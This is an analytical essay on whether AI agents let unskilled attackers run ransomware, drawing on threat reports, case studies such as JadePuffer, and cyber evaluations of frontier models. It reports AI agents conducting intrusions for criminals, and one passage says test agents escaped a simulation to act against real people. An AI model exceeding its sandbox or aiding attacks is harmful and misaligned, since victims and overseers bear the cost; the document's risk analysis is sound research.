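Unlike forum researchers, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, can read offenders' conversations with the model. Its *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (March 2025) mentioned a novice who had used Claude to build malware beyond their own ability.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a seller based in Britain who had been advertising ransomware on criminal forums since at least January. He charged from $400 for the program to $1,200 for a tool to hide it from antivirus software. Anthropic says he seemed unable to write the encryption or fix faults without Claude, which would mean that AI supplied a skill he did not have.

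The skill was not scarce, however, because LockBit's leaked ransomware builder was already free. Anthropic names no victim of the seller's program, and his customers would still have had to break into a company before using it.

It is also hard to tell from a log whether somebody could not do the work or preferred not to. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew the inner workings of Windows well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Anthropic makes a better case that its users lacked skill when it describes North Koreans who held remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. It gives reconstructed examples of their questions, including how to use Outlook and what a smiley face meant, but none for the ransomware seller.

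The August report's best-known case is a lone extortionist who used Claude's coding agent against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The agent helped him break in, sorted the stolen data, suggested how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes. The demands sometimes exceeded $500,000. Anthropic's claim that one person could now have the impact of a whole team is about labour, and doesn't establish what he could do before. He had given the agent a file setting out his preferred methods and how to rank targets, which suggests that he knew what a break-in involves, though he may have copied the file.

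A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, went further in a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its examples is a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks, apparently alone. He got inside at least 14 of 42 targets and built a search engine to look up supporters of a political movement in stolen data. Anthropic says that AI turns "low-level" activists into advanced threats, but doesn't say how skilled this man already was.

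Another case involves two undergraduates in a Chinese-speaking espionage group that targeted about fifty organisations. Neither was a beginner. Both were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at one security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

Part of the disagreement comes from what Anthropic means by uplift. It asks how much more harm an attacker did with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. By that measure, giving an expert extra speed or labour counts as much as giving a beginner a missing skill. The changes Anthropic describes are mostly in labour that attackers now delegate, such as exploring networks, building tools and processing stolen data.

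Its evidence about suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it, bears more directly on skill. These attackers often did not understand the systems they had entered. They gave the agent a general goal and left it to examine the system, write the code it needed and keep trying. In one case an attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Tacit skill ought to matter most when attackers have to find their way through unfamiliar systems, and AI seems to have done much of that work for them. But the attackers belonged to a network that had carried out several large thefts, so they may have known enough to notice when the agent made mistakes.

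Anthropic has also compared attackers of different abilities, using 832 accounts it banned between March 2025 and March 2026. According to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average, and the most skilled used about 20. Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now stand out for how they organise their work rather than for their technical skill.

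However, some of the techniques people tried may not have worked, and the sample probably leaves out many failures. Help Net Security's *AI is helping low-skill hackers pull off advanced cyberattacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that it included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. A beginner who asked a few questions, got nowhere and left would seldom have produced that much detail.

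### JadePuffer

In late June 2026 an attacker whom the security firm Sysdig calls JadePuffer used an AI agent to get into an exposed server, move to the victim's main database and encrypt it. When one piece of attack code failed, the agent rewrote it in 31 seconds. In a report quoted in Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER*, Sysdig calls this the first documented extortion operation that a language model drove "end-to-end".

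The description overstates the agent's role. CyberScoop, which interviewed Sysdig, says the agent did not carry out every step. RUSI says a person chose the target, built the infrastructure and oversaw the attack at every stage.

That person does not seem to have been good at ransomware. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) calls the operator "distinctly unskilled" because nobody had stored the keys needed to decrypt the data. It also says there was no bitcoin address for the ransom. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports the same Expel analyst as saying that there was an address but that the model may have invented it. Either way, a victim might have had no way to pay, and paying would not have recovered the data.

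JadePuffer is probably the best public example of AI helping someone carry out an attack they might not have managed alone. The agent did most of the technical work, but the extortion went wrong. An experienced affiliate would know that a ransom depends on being able to restore the files, and a ransomware service would have managed the keys and payments.

But the operator's lack of skill is inferred from mistakes that the agent may have made. A competent attacker who was trying out an agent and didn't check its work would have left much the same traces. A Sysdig specialist told Axios that someone with "no ransomware skills whatsoever" could potentially run the same kind of operation, but she was predicting what other people might do, which doesn't establish what this attacker could do.

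### The attack on British schools

On 3 November 2026 the security firm Bitdefender described an attack by an affiliate of 3AM, an existing ransomware service. The affiliate broke into a school in Britain, then linked its network to other schools' networks to reach them too. Baciu thinks a person chose each new task while an AI model worked through the errors (*3AM Hits European Schools*).

He bases this largely on timing. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later, tried a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, and ran a complete rewrite after another 47 seconds. Someone writing by hand should have needed longer for the rewrite. Over nine retries the gap was always between 40 and 101 seconds, however large the change, whereas the attacker usually took several minutes to begin something new. One command also contained the kind of mistake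 a model makes when it generates commands without checking the manual.

Nine retries are not many, and an attacker with prepared alternatives could have made them just as quickly. Baciu could not examine the attacker's machine, so he does not know which model was involved or whether a person was copying text to and from a chatbot.

There is no direct evidence of the affiliate's earlier skill. He was probably not a complete beginner, because a ransomware service had already accepted him, which is difficult for a newcomer without a reputation. Linking the schools' networks meant getting many settings right in the correct order, and reading the error whenever one was wrong. The timing of the commands would look the same whether an AI model saved an experienced system administrator an afternoon or did work that somebody with no experience of managing networks could not do.

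### How both sides can be right

Some of the disagreement comes from the dates. The threads that Dupont and colleagues studied end in July 2025 and those that Hughes and colleagues studied end in December 2025, before JadePuffer, the attack on the schools and most of the period that Anthropic's 2026 report covers. The tools had changed by the time of these later events. Forum members were mostly discussing chatbots, whose code they had to run and repair themselves. An agent runs the code, reads the error and tries again, so a beginner who cannot tell which part has broken may no longer need to. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that a major innovation might still emerge in 2026.

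Anthropic's cases do not show what the strongest models can do for a beginner either. The attackers in its 2026 report used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Anthropic found no cyberattacks that used its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

The dates cannot explain everything, because the British ransomware seller was advertising while both groups of researchers were collecting data, and one of the forums he used was among Dupont and colleagues' sources. But both studies looked for discussions of AI. If his advertisements did not mention AI, they would have looked like any other ransomware advertisements, and only Anthropic could see that AI had written the program. Forum studies may therefore miss the beginners whom AI helped most.

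The two sides also describe different groups of people. Suppose 10,000 beginners tried to use AI for crime and ten of them managed to extort a company. The forum researchers would be right that AI does little for most beginners, and Anthropic would also be right that it had made some of them dangerous. Ten would be a significant number, since only 80 affiliates ever received a ransom through LockBit's original programme.

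Nobody knows how often beginners succeed at cybercrime with AI's help. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The forum studies include more of the failures but can't confirm successes. Nobody has shown in any of these cases that a known beginner broke into a company with an AI agent and collected a ransom. JadePuffer's operator came closest, if he was a beginner, but nobody recorded what he could do without the agent. In a controlled trial, researchers can measure what beginners can do on their own before giving them AI.

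## What current AI cyber evaluations measure

Most published tests of AI hacking ability measure what a model can do by itself, and do not compare people who have AI with people who do not. What the results mean for a beginner depends on how the beginner would use the model. If the model only gives advice, the beginner's own skill limits what they can do with it, but if it can finish a whole attack by itself, the beginner's lack of skill may not matter.

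Developers and government institutes test models with knowledge questions, capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges. A fourth kind of test compares how people perform with and without AI, and it is the only one that measures uplift directly.

### Knowledge questions

For a knowledge question, testers describe a situation to the model and compare its answer with an answer key. The model doesn't have to act on its answer.

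Biologists have gone furthest in using such questions to test tacit skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released on 3 September, describes 60 multiple-choice questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Some have answers that only people who have tried the procedure should know. Astra answered 63% correctly, compared with 80% for the answers most experts agreed on. Astra refused many of the questions, and counting every refusal as correct gives an upper limit of 90%.

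For another test, scientists wrote down laboratory procedures they had used, added realistic mistakes and asked what had gone wrong. Astra scored 48% on these 156 questions. Among 12 experts with doctorates, a score of 36% put someone in the top fifth. OpenAI thinks both tests may now be too easy to distinguish between new models.

In Collins's terms, questions like these can test only relational tacit knowledge, because someone has to write down the correct answer before responses can be marked. High scores suggest that AI can fill many of the gaps manuals leave. But the questions describe the failure, so they don't test whether AI can notice it, which someone has to do first in real work.

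### Capture-the-flag tasks

A capture-the-flag task is a contained security puzzle with a checkable answer. The model gets a target and some tools, and usually has to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. Unlike a quiz, the task requires the model to act, but the goal is specified, a solution is guaranteed to exist, and failed attempts don't alert anyone.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sorts its tasks by the experience a person would typically need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 tasks:

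- 18 for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as data analysts
- 25 for people with roughly one to three years' experience in security
- 19 for people with three to ten years' experience
- 8 for people with more than ten years' experience

These levels describe the tasks, and AISI did not test how far a data analyst could get with the model. Solving a problem written for experts also doesn't show that a model has an expert's judgement, because much of an expert's work is finding out which problem needs solving.

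No model could complete any of the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 68.6% for the same model and 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The two figures for Mythos Preview differ by about four points, so a gap of a few points between models means little.

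AISI also converts its results into a "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long an expert would need, that a model completes with a given reliability. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the required reliability is 80%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models at each date:

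H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the time horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time. In February 2026 AISI estimated d at 4.7 months, which would make the time horizon nearly six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above this curve. They solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits properly. The estimates for long tasks are also uncertain because only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

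A time horizon measures the length of a task rather than the skill it needs. A ten-minute task may require years of practice that a ten-hour one doesn't. AISI acknowledges that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard. A longer time horizon could therefore mean that AI is replacing labour, skill or both.

OpenAI has retired its own capture-the-flag tests because its models had become too good at them. One replacement, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a description of each flaw, the correction and standard tools. It then has to turn the flaw into a working attack, and a program checks for 16 signs of progress. For flaw i, the score sᵢ is 1 if any of five attempts gains full control. Otherwise it is kᵢ/16, where kᵢ is the number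 of different signs seen across the five attempts. The overall score is the average:

S = (1/41) Σ sᵢ

Astra scored 100%, but it would have got the same score if it had failed four times out of five on every flaw. The result shows that Astra can succeed on each flaw, but not how reliably.

Astra may also have memorized some of the answers. In one case it could not exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one that it recalled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second version of the test with 20 newer flaws, all published after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unreported flaws, which it can't have learned from a published description.

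OpenAI's system card compares the two models on other tests too. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, ran the last three in the table.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 99.2% within four attempts | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 targets inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 10 | 1 |
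| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete long attack scenarios | 9 of 10 at least once | 6 of 10 |
| Atomic Challenges | Use single skills | 20 of 22 | Not given |

The most informative result for ransomware comes from the Atomic Challenges, where Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks but 52% in evasion. Evasion means avoiding detection, a skill affiliates can hardly practise safely. The whole set has only 22 challenges, so the evasion score depends on a few of them.

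Models can also be good at one part of an attack and much worse at the next. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Anthropic's stronger Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at turning them into working attacks. Anthropic says it chose not to train Opus 5 on offensive tasks. A beginner using such a model might learn where a flaw is and still be unable to exploit it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reports the strongest cyber abilities of any model the company had released by then. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and that model matched or beat Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests. The company has since replaced both versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial security work can apply to use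 Mythos, while everyone else gets Fable, which has stronger safeguards.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for safely testing multi-step attacks. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. It has to find its own way through the network and keep track of what it has found, as an affiliate does after buying a login.

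In the tests AISI published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished this range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in three. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It did so in three of ten attempts. By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

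These results are good evidence that models can do some of the work that Black Basta's second office couldn't do. But AISI's designers built a chain of weaknesses into each range, so there is always a way through. A real network may not have one, so an attacker has to judge when to give up.

The ranges also have no active defenders or defensive software. Models aren't penalised for setting off alerts, so a model can try every possible way in and still get full marks. AISI is adding active defences, but its published results don't show how often a model would finish before somebody noticed the attack.

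These networks also have no employees to deceive, and no partners or frightened victims to deal with. A range can show that an agent can reach a company's backups, but not whether its user could then get the company to pay. AISI's *Incident Report* does describe some agents, though, that went outside the simulation during tests in July 2026 and took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

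When a model gets stuck, it is often unclear why. AISI notes that the model may lack the skill for a particular step, or may be unable to sustain a long plan. A patient beginner with no security knowledge could restate the plan whenever the model loses track of it, but would need to know how to do a step that the model can't.

Completing the range six times out of ten might be enough for a criminal who can choose another victim, though it would be poor for a product. The computing is also cheap compared with a login that costs thousands of dollars. An attempt at the range with AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. That model did not complete the range, and newer ones may cost more. Failures could matter more if they are detected, since a failed attack may use up the login and warn the company.

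### Agents without an expert's help

OpenAI has run the most direct test of whether a model needs a skilled user. Its experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and ordinary research tools, then let it work with up to 64 subordinate agents. They monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but could not contribute ideas or steer the research. Normally, OpenAI says, a researcher points the agent at a promising part of the program and stops it from following dead ends.

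After 29 hours, Astra had found several unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started from an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

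For this kind of research, then, the supervisor does not need to supply expert ideas. Some expertise was still needed, because people prepared the environment and recognised that the first success was against an easier target. A beginner might have tried the unfinished attack on a real victim and not understood why it failed.

Irregular's results were less impressive. It saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of its seven hardest challenges. Irregular used different targets from OpenAI, and its test environments had no public internet access, while OpenAI gave Astra web access. Both results can be right, and together they suggest Astra's success depends heavily on the target and the resources it has.

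The tests also measure capabilities that most users cannot access. OpenAI says its published comparison of Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol reflects a programme for approved defenders rather than the ordinary product. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Criminals may soon get similar abilities without those restrictions. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and modify it, so its developer can't monitor users or withdraw it. AISI found that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, though the comparison left out the most capable closed models. One of the open-weight models, GLM-5.2, cost an estimated $46 per attempt at the range. AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat their recent jump in ability.

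### Comparing people with and without AI

A controlled trial would randomly divide similar people into two groups and give them the same task, with AI available to only one group. Both groups would have the same manuals, software and internet access. If p₁ is the share who succeed with AI and p₀ the share who succeed without it, the uplift is

U = p₁ − p₀

Such trials need more people than one might expect. If 10% of beginners succeeded without AI and 30% succeeded with it, researchers would need about 60 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A smaller effect would require many more.

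*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, February 2026) is a detailed case study of one beginner. She was one of the paper's two authors, a computing student with about six years' experience of running computer systems but almost none in security. Over nearly a year she learned to use an AI agent system and tried to solve capture-the-flag challenges with it. The researchers compared her results on five challenges from an Austrian competition with the answers of 29 people who had tried them before.

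| Challenge | Others who solved it | Others' average time | Student's time | Others' average attempts | Student's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a program (beginner) | 89% of 18 | 1.8 hours | 7 hours | 4.4 | 19 |
| Attacking a website (easy) | 100% of 7 | 0.8 hours | 1 hour | 1.7 | 5 |
| Decoding a text message (easy) | 100% of 10 | 2.3 hours | 1 hour | 2.7 | 5 |
| Cryptography (medium) | 25% of 4 | 3.3 hours | 10 hours, unsolved | 2.3 | 20 |
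| Analysing a program (hard) | 50% of 4 | 7.7 hours | 4 hours | 5.0 | 10 |

The student solved four of the five challenges, including the hardest. She made more attempts than average on every challenge but spent less time on each attempt. This looks more like trying many ideas quickly than having an expert's sense of which one will work. On the beginner's challenge, the AI could not use one of its tools properly, so she had to do a calculation by hand, which took extra time.

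But the averages are a weak comparison. Participants reported their own times, as few as four answered for some challenges, and the cryptography average includes three people who never solved that challenge. Her ten hours may therefore reflect persistence as much as difficulty. Most of the 29 also had some experience working with AI, so the averages don't represent people without it.

Nobody measured how the student would have done without AI, so the study can't show how much of her success came from it. Schachner and Wachter acknowledge that her background in computing probably helped. The study may also underestimate what AI can do now, because she mostly used Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, which are much weaker than the models in AISI's recent tests.

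The student said afterwards that she could do beginner-level tasks independently. If so, AI had helped her learn a skill as well as supplying skill she lacked. Researchers could check this by setting her a similar task without AI. Schachner and Wachter cite programming research suggesting that people who use AI for tasks requiring a new skill learn less of that skill.

AI developers have done more of this work with people in biology than in their published cyber tests. OpenAI has run trials of whether AI helps people in the laboratory, and says more trials could change its assessment of Astra's biological risk. For cyber, it relied on automated tests and experts supervising Astra. Anthropic also reports human-run evaluations for biology and chemistry, while the four cyber capability tests in its September card are ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two exercises based on real software.

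Testing AI agents without people is reasonable if the main danger is an agent that needs no help. A program can score thousands of agent attempts, while a trial with people takes months, and the models may be out of date by the end. But agent-only tests can't measure how much of the remaining work a beginner could do when the agent gets stuck.

### How developers define the person being helped

Many AI developers have safety frameworks that set out which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger protection. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the cyber thresholds in frameworks from 2024 and 2025. Some thresholds specify the kind of person the model would help, and others describe only the attack.

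| Developer | Person | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations | "Material uplift" that lets the person discover valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
| Microsoft, critical level | A low-skilled actor, or a well-resourced expert | "Meaningful uplift" in finding and exploiting major flaws, or new strategies against hardened targets for the expert |
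| Google | Not named in the threshold | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| OpenAI, critical level | None needed | Attacks on many hardened systems without human intervention, or new attack strategies from only a high-level goal |
| Magic | A malicious expert, or a talented computer science undergraduate | A tenfold cut in the expert's costs, or a substantial chance that the undergraduate could break critical infrastructure with three months and $1 million of computing |

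Amazon's moderately skilled actor has studied offensive operations at university level, and so already has much of the codified knowledge, though perhaps little practice. A model could therefore stay below Amazon's threshold, which is about discovering new flaws, even if it helped a complete beginner use a stolen password to move through a company's network.

OpenAI's critical cyber threshold needs no description of the user because it concerns an AI agent working alone. But its lower threshold for biology covers models that give meaningful help to "novice" actors, who would still have to do the laboratory work.

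Jackson and colleagues criticise words such as "material", "meaningful" and "significant" because most frameworks don't define them numerically. Part of the problem is choosing between absolute and relative increases. Suppose AI raises the share of beginners who can complete an attack from 1% to 2%. That is an increase of only one percentage point, but it doubles the number of successful attackers. A rise from 40% to 41% is also one percentage point, but it increases the number of successful attackers by only 2.5%. If a rule uses the word "material" without defining it, a developer could count only the first change as material or treat both the same.

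An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested that a model could count as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important cyber tasks. OpenAI later dropped this threshold, and Jackson and colleagues could not find out why. The threshold would have counted time saved by an expert, but it could have missed the gain to a beginner who previously couldn't do the task at all.

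Most frameworks also compare a new model with what earlier AI systems could do, rather than with people working without AI. If each model adds only a little to the last, every step may look acceptable even as the total uplift grows large. Amazon's baseline is better because it covers "other publicly available research or tools", although those could still include earlier models.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found similar vagueness beyond cyber. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that adopted its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests clearer commitments were possible. The study judged written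 commitments, so a company could do better or worse in practice.

Meta's framework comes closest to addressing ransomware. In one of its scenarios, an AI system automates an entire attack on a well-protected company, for example to extract a ransom, for much less than such services cost on the black market. Testers could therefore compare the cost of an AI attack with the prices criminals pay. But Meta proposes to look for reliable success at complex capture-the-flag challenges, which don't test whether defenders would notice the attack or whether the victim would pay.

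## Matching tests to the barriers seen in the leaks

A ransomware attacker earns nothing until a victim pays, so an AI system that removes one barrier may only bring the attacker to the next. Most published tests cover the technical steps in the middle of an attack, from the first login to control of the network. The leaks show that groups also lost people and money at other stages.

For each barrier, the table lists the evidence from the leaks and a test that could show whether AI has removed it. The last column refers to published evaluations by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and academic researchers. There may also be unpublished tests.

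| Barrier | Evidence that it limited groups | Test that could detect its removal | Does one exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written know-how | Weak: Conti's manual became public in 2021 without a clear rise in successful beginners | Set tasks for people with AI and people with a good manual | Partly: question sets test models, but not against people using a manual |
| Practised judgement | Fairly good: Black Basta's second office had working logins but could not finish an attack | Beginners and experienced people on unfamiliar, defended networks, with and without AI | Partly: agents have completed simulated networks alone, mostly without defenders |
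| Labour | Good: Conti hired constantly and kept its attackers on call over New Year | Hours of human work per completed task; number of tasks one person can supervise | Partly: AISI measures task length and computing cost, but not the supervisor's hours |
| Access | Mixed: groups could buy logins, but Conti took weeks to replace its lost machines | Share of people who gain entry to a test network on a fixed budget | Partly: some tests cover finding flaws, but AISI's best-known range starts with access |
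| Coordination | Good: Conti left victims waiting for answers and lost track of who did what | Teams that share a task for weeks while members join and leave | Not in these evaluations |
| Trust | Good: an affiliate of The Gentlemen cheated the group, and few Silent Ransom Group recruits were usable | Number of outside partners a person needs to finish a project | Not in these evaluations |
| Payout | Good: 39 LockBit affiliates negotiated with victims and apparently received nothing | Simulated negotiations with professionals playing the victim; a check that the attacker can restore the files | Not in these evaluations |

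Trust is probably the hardest barrier to test. AI can help a criminal avoid having to trust a stranger from a forum by doing the work the stranger would have been hired for, as when the administrator of The Gentlemen built his panel without hiring a developer. Researchers could give people AI and a project that normally needs a hired specialist, then count how often they still want one.

Payout is hard to test because professional negotiators playing victims would have no angry customers and no money at stake. Such a test would measure how well an AI system argues, but not how often real companies pay. The share of affiliates who get paid, which Britain's National Crime Agency published for LockBit, is a better guide to that, although it also changes for reasons unrelated to AI.

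### Which stages cost the most

Testers can't cover every part of an attack equally well. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose concentrating on bottlenecks, the stages that use up most of an attacker's resources. They argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could greatly reduce the resources these stages require.

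Their method divides an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to "actions on objectives", such as copying the victim's data. They first collect typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They then look for the bottleneck stages in each attack, build tests for those stages, and combine the results into an estimate of how much an AI system cuts the attacker's costs.

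To find the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten security specialists at Google what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, including Conti's attack on Ireland's health service. Each estimate was for a Google security expert of median skill working without AI. The researchers converted working days into money at a salary of $500,000 and added other expenses. They called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total cost. Preparing the attack software was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and made up 36% of the cost on average. Researching the target was a bottleneck in seven and made up 19%.

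These figures show where an attack needs labour and money, but they reveal little about skill because every estimate assumes the same capable expert. A stage that takes the expert an hour will fall far below 10%, even though a beginner may not be able to do it at all. The same specialists could repeat their estimates for a beginner with a manual. The stages whose estimates rose most would be the ones that depend most on skill.

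Ransomware affiliates also don't have to do part of the most expensive stage themselves, because the core team supplies the ransomware. The 13 cases include government operations, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, that had to build much more of their own software. The seven stages don't include a separate one for getting paid.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, and serve only to show how stages combine. Suppose an attack has five necessary stages and a beginner has a 50% chance of completing each. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the whole attack is the product of the five:

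P = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄ · p₅ = 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1%

An AI system that raises two of the stages to 90% brings the chance of a successful attack to 10.1%. If it raises all five to 90%, the chance is 59%. A test that covered only the two improved stages would show a 90% success rate on each, even though about nine in ten attacks would still fail.

The beginner can also try again. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

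Q = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

Over 20 attempts, a 3.1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 47% chance of at least one success, and a 10.1% chance becomes 88%. The beginner could also reach 88% by making about 67 attempts instead of 20, with no improvement at the two stages. An AI system that only saves labour, and so allows more attempts, could therefore produce as many successful attacks as one that supplies missing ability.

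One weak stage can make the whole attack likely to fail, even if the beginner does well at the others. If the beginner has a 90% chance of success at each of four stages but only a 10% chance of getting the victim to pay, the attack succeeds 6.6% of the time.

### What the example leaves out

A company with poor defences tends to be weak in several places, so an attacker who gets through the first stage of a real attack is more likely to get through the rest. In the extreme case, half of all companies would stop the attacker at every stage and the other half at none. The chance of passing any one stage would still be 50%, but the chance of completing the attack would also be 50%, instead of the 3.1% it would be if the stages were independent.

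Repeated attempts are not independent either, which matters especially for tacit skill. Suppose half of all beginners can never do one of the five stages, because they lack the skill, and the other half always can. The average chance of success in a single attempt is still 3.1%. But over 20 attempts, only 36% of beginners succeed at least once, compared with 47% if attempts were independent, and that figure can't exceed 50% however many attempts they make. Repetition can make up for bad luck, but it makes up for missing skill only if people learn from their failures. Testers should therefore publish who failed at which stage as well as the average, because the average would be the same whether beginners failed through bad luck or missing skill.

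Repetition also has drawbacks for attackers, because each attempt may use up a login and gives the police another chance to notice. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated how AI would change the risk from nine kinds of attack, two of them ransomware. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest source of change. Most of the estimates came from an AI model simulating security experts, and they were based on the assumption that detection and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. The Rhysida affiliate's use of an agent to keep trying everything at once suggests that this assumption may be too cautious.

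Attackers can pay to get past some stages. If a purchased login raises the chance of success at one stage of the invented attack from 50% to 100%, the overall chance doubles to 6.3%. An AI system that completes the same stage 90% of the time raises the overall chance to 5.6%. The system saves the attacker the price of the login but doesn't make the attack more likely to succeed than buying the login would.

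Defenders use AI too. If AI raises an attacker's chance of success at two stages to 90%, while better defences cut it at the other three from 50% to 35%, the chance of completing all five is 3.5%, almost the same as at the start. A test on a fixed network can't measure the effect of better defences because the network's defences don't change.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a way of calculating such chances when the stages depend on one another. Jackson and colleagues propose using these networks to replace vaguely worded risk thresholds. Each node stands for something uncertain, such as how well an AI system does a task or whether defenders notice an attack, and has a probability for each of its possible states. An arrow from one node to another means the first node's state affects the second's probabilities. When someone enters new evidence, such as a test result, a program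 updates the probabilities throughout the network.

A developer could then define a threshold as a given probability of a given harm and see how close a new model comes to it. The developer could also change one node at a time to find out which affects the result most. If better technical skill hardly changed the result but a higher chance of payment changed it a lot, testers would know to look next at how models affect the chance of payment.

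Where data are scarce, the network can start from expert opinion. It treats an expert's estimate as if it came from a number of observed cases, with a larger number for a more confident expert. In another invented example, an expert puts the chance of completing a stage at 30%, and the estimate gets the weight of ten cases, which is equivalent to three successes in ten. If 20 of 40 people then complete the stage in a trial, the new estimate is (3 + 20) / (10 + 40), or 46%.

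Police and leaked records can supply some of the starting figures. In LockBit's original programme, 76% of affiliates created ransomware for an attack, 80% of those went on to negotiate, and 67% of those received a ransom. Multiplying the three rates shows that 41% of all affiliates received a ransom. The rates can be multiplied even though the stages are connected, because each rate covers only affiliates who had completed the previous stage. But the rates describe affiliates, many of whom attacked more than once, so they overstate the chance that a single attack succeeds.

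Murray and colleagues use the same principle for single attacks. If sᵢ means that the attacker completes step i, then

P(success) = ∏ P(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

They multiply together the chances that an attacker completes each step, given that the attacker has completed all the earlier ones. Their baseline is a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They then ask how each chance would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two existing tests, one of capture-the-flag tasks and the other of real software flaws.

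The estimates depended heavily on who made them. Nine security experts made estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, and an AI model playing five different experts made estimates for all nine kinds of attack. Where the estimates could be compared, the human experts expected a much larger increase in risk than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the simulated experts' estimates even produced a lower risk with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' predictions that AI tools would mislead attackers, and partly to a fault of the method, the narrow ranges in the simulated estimates. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

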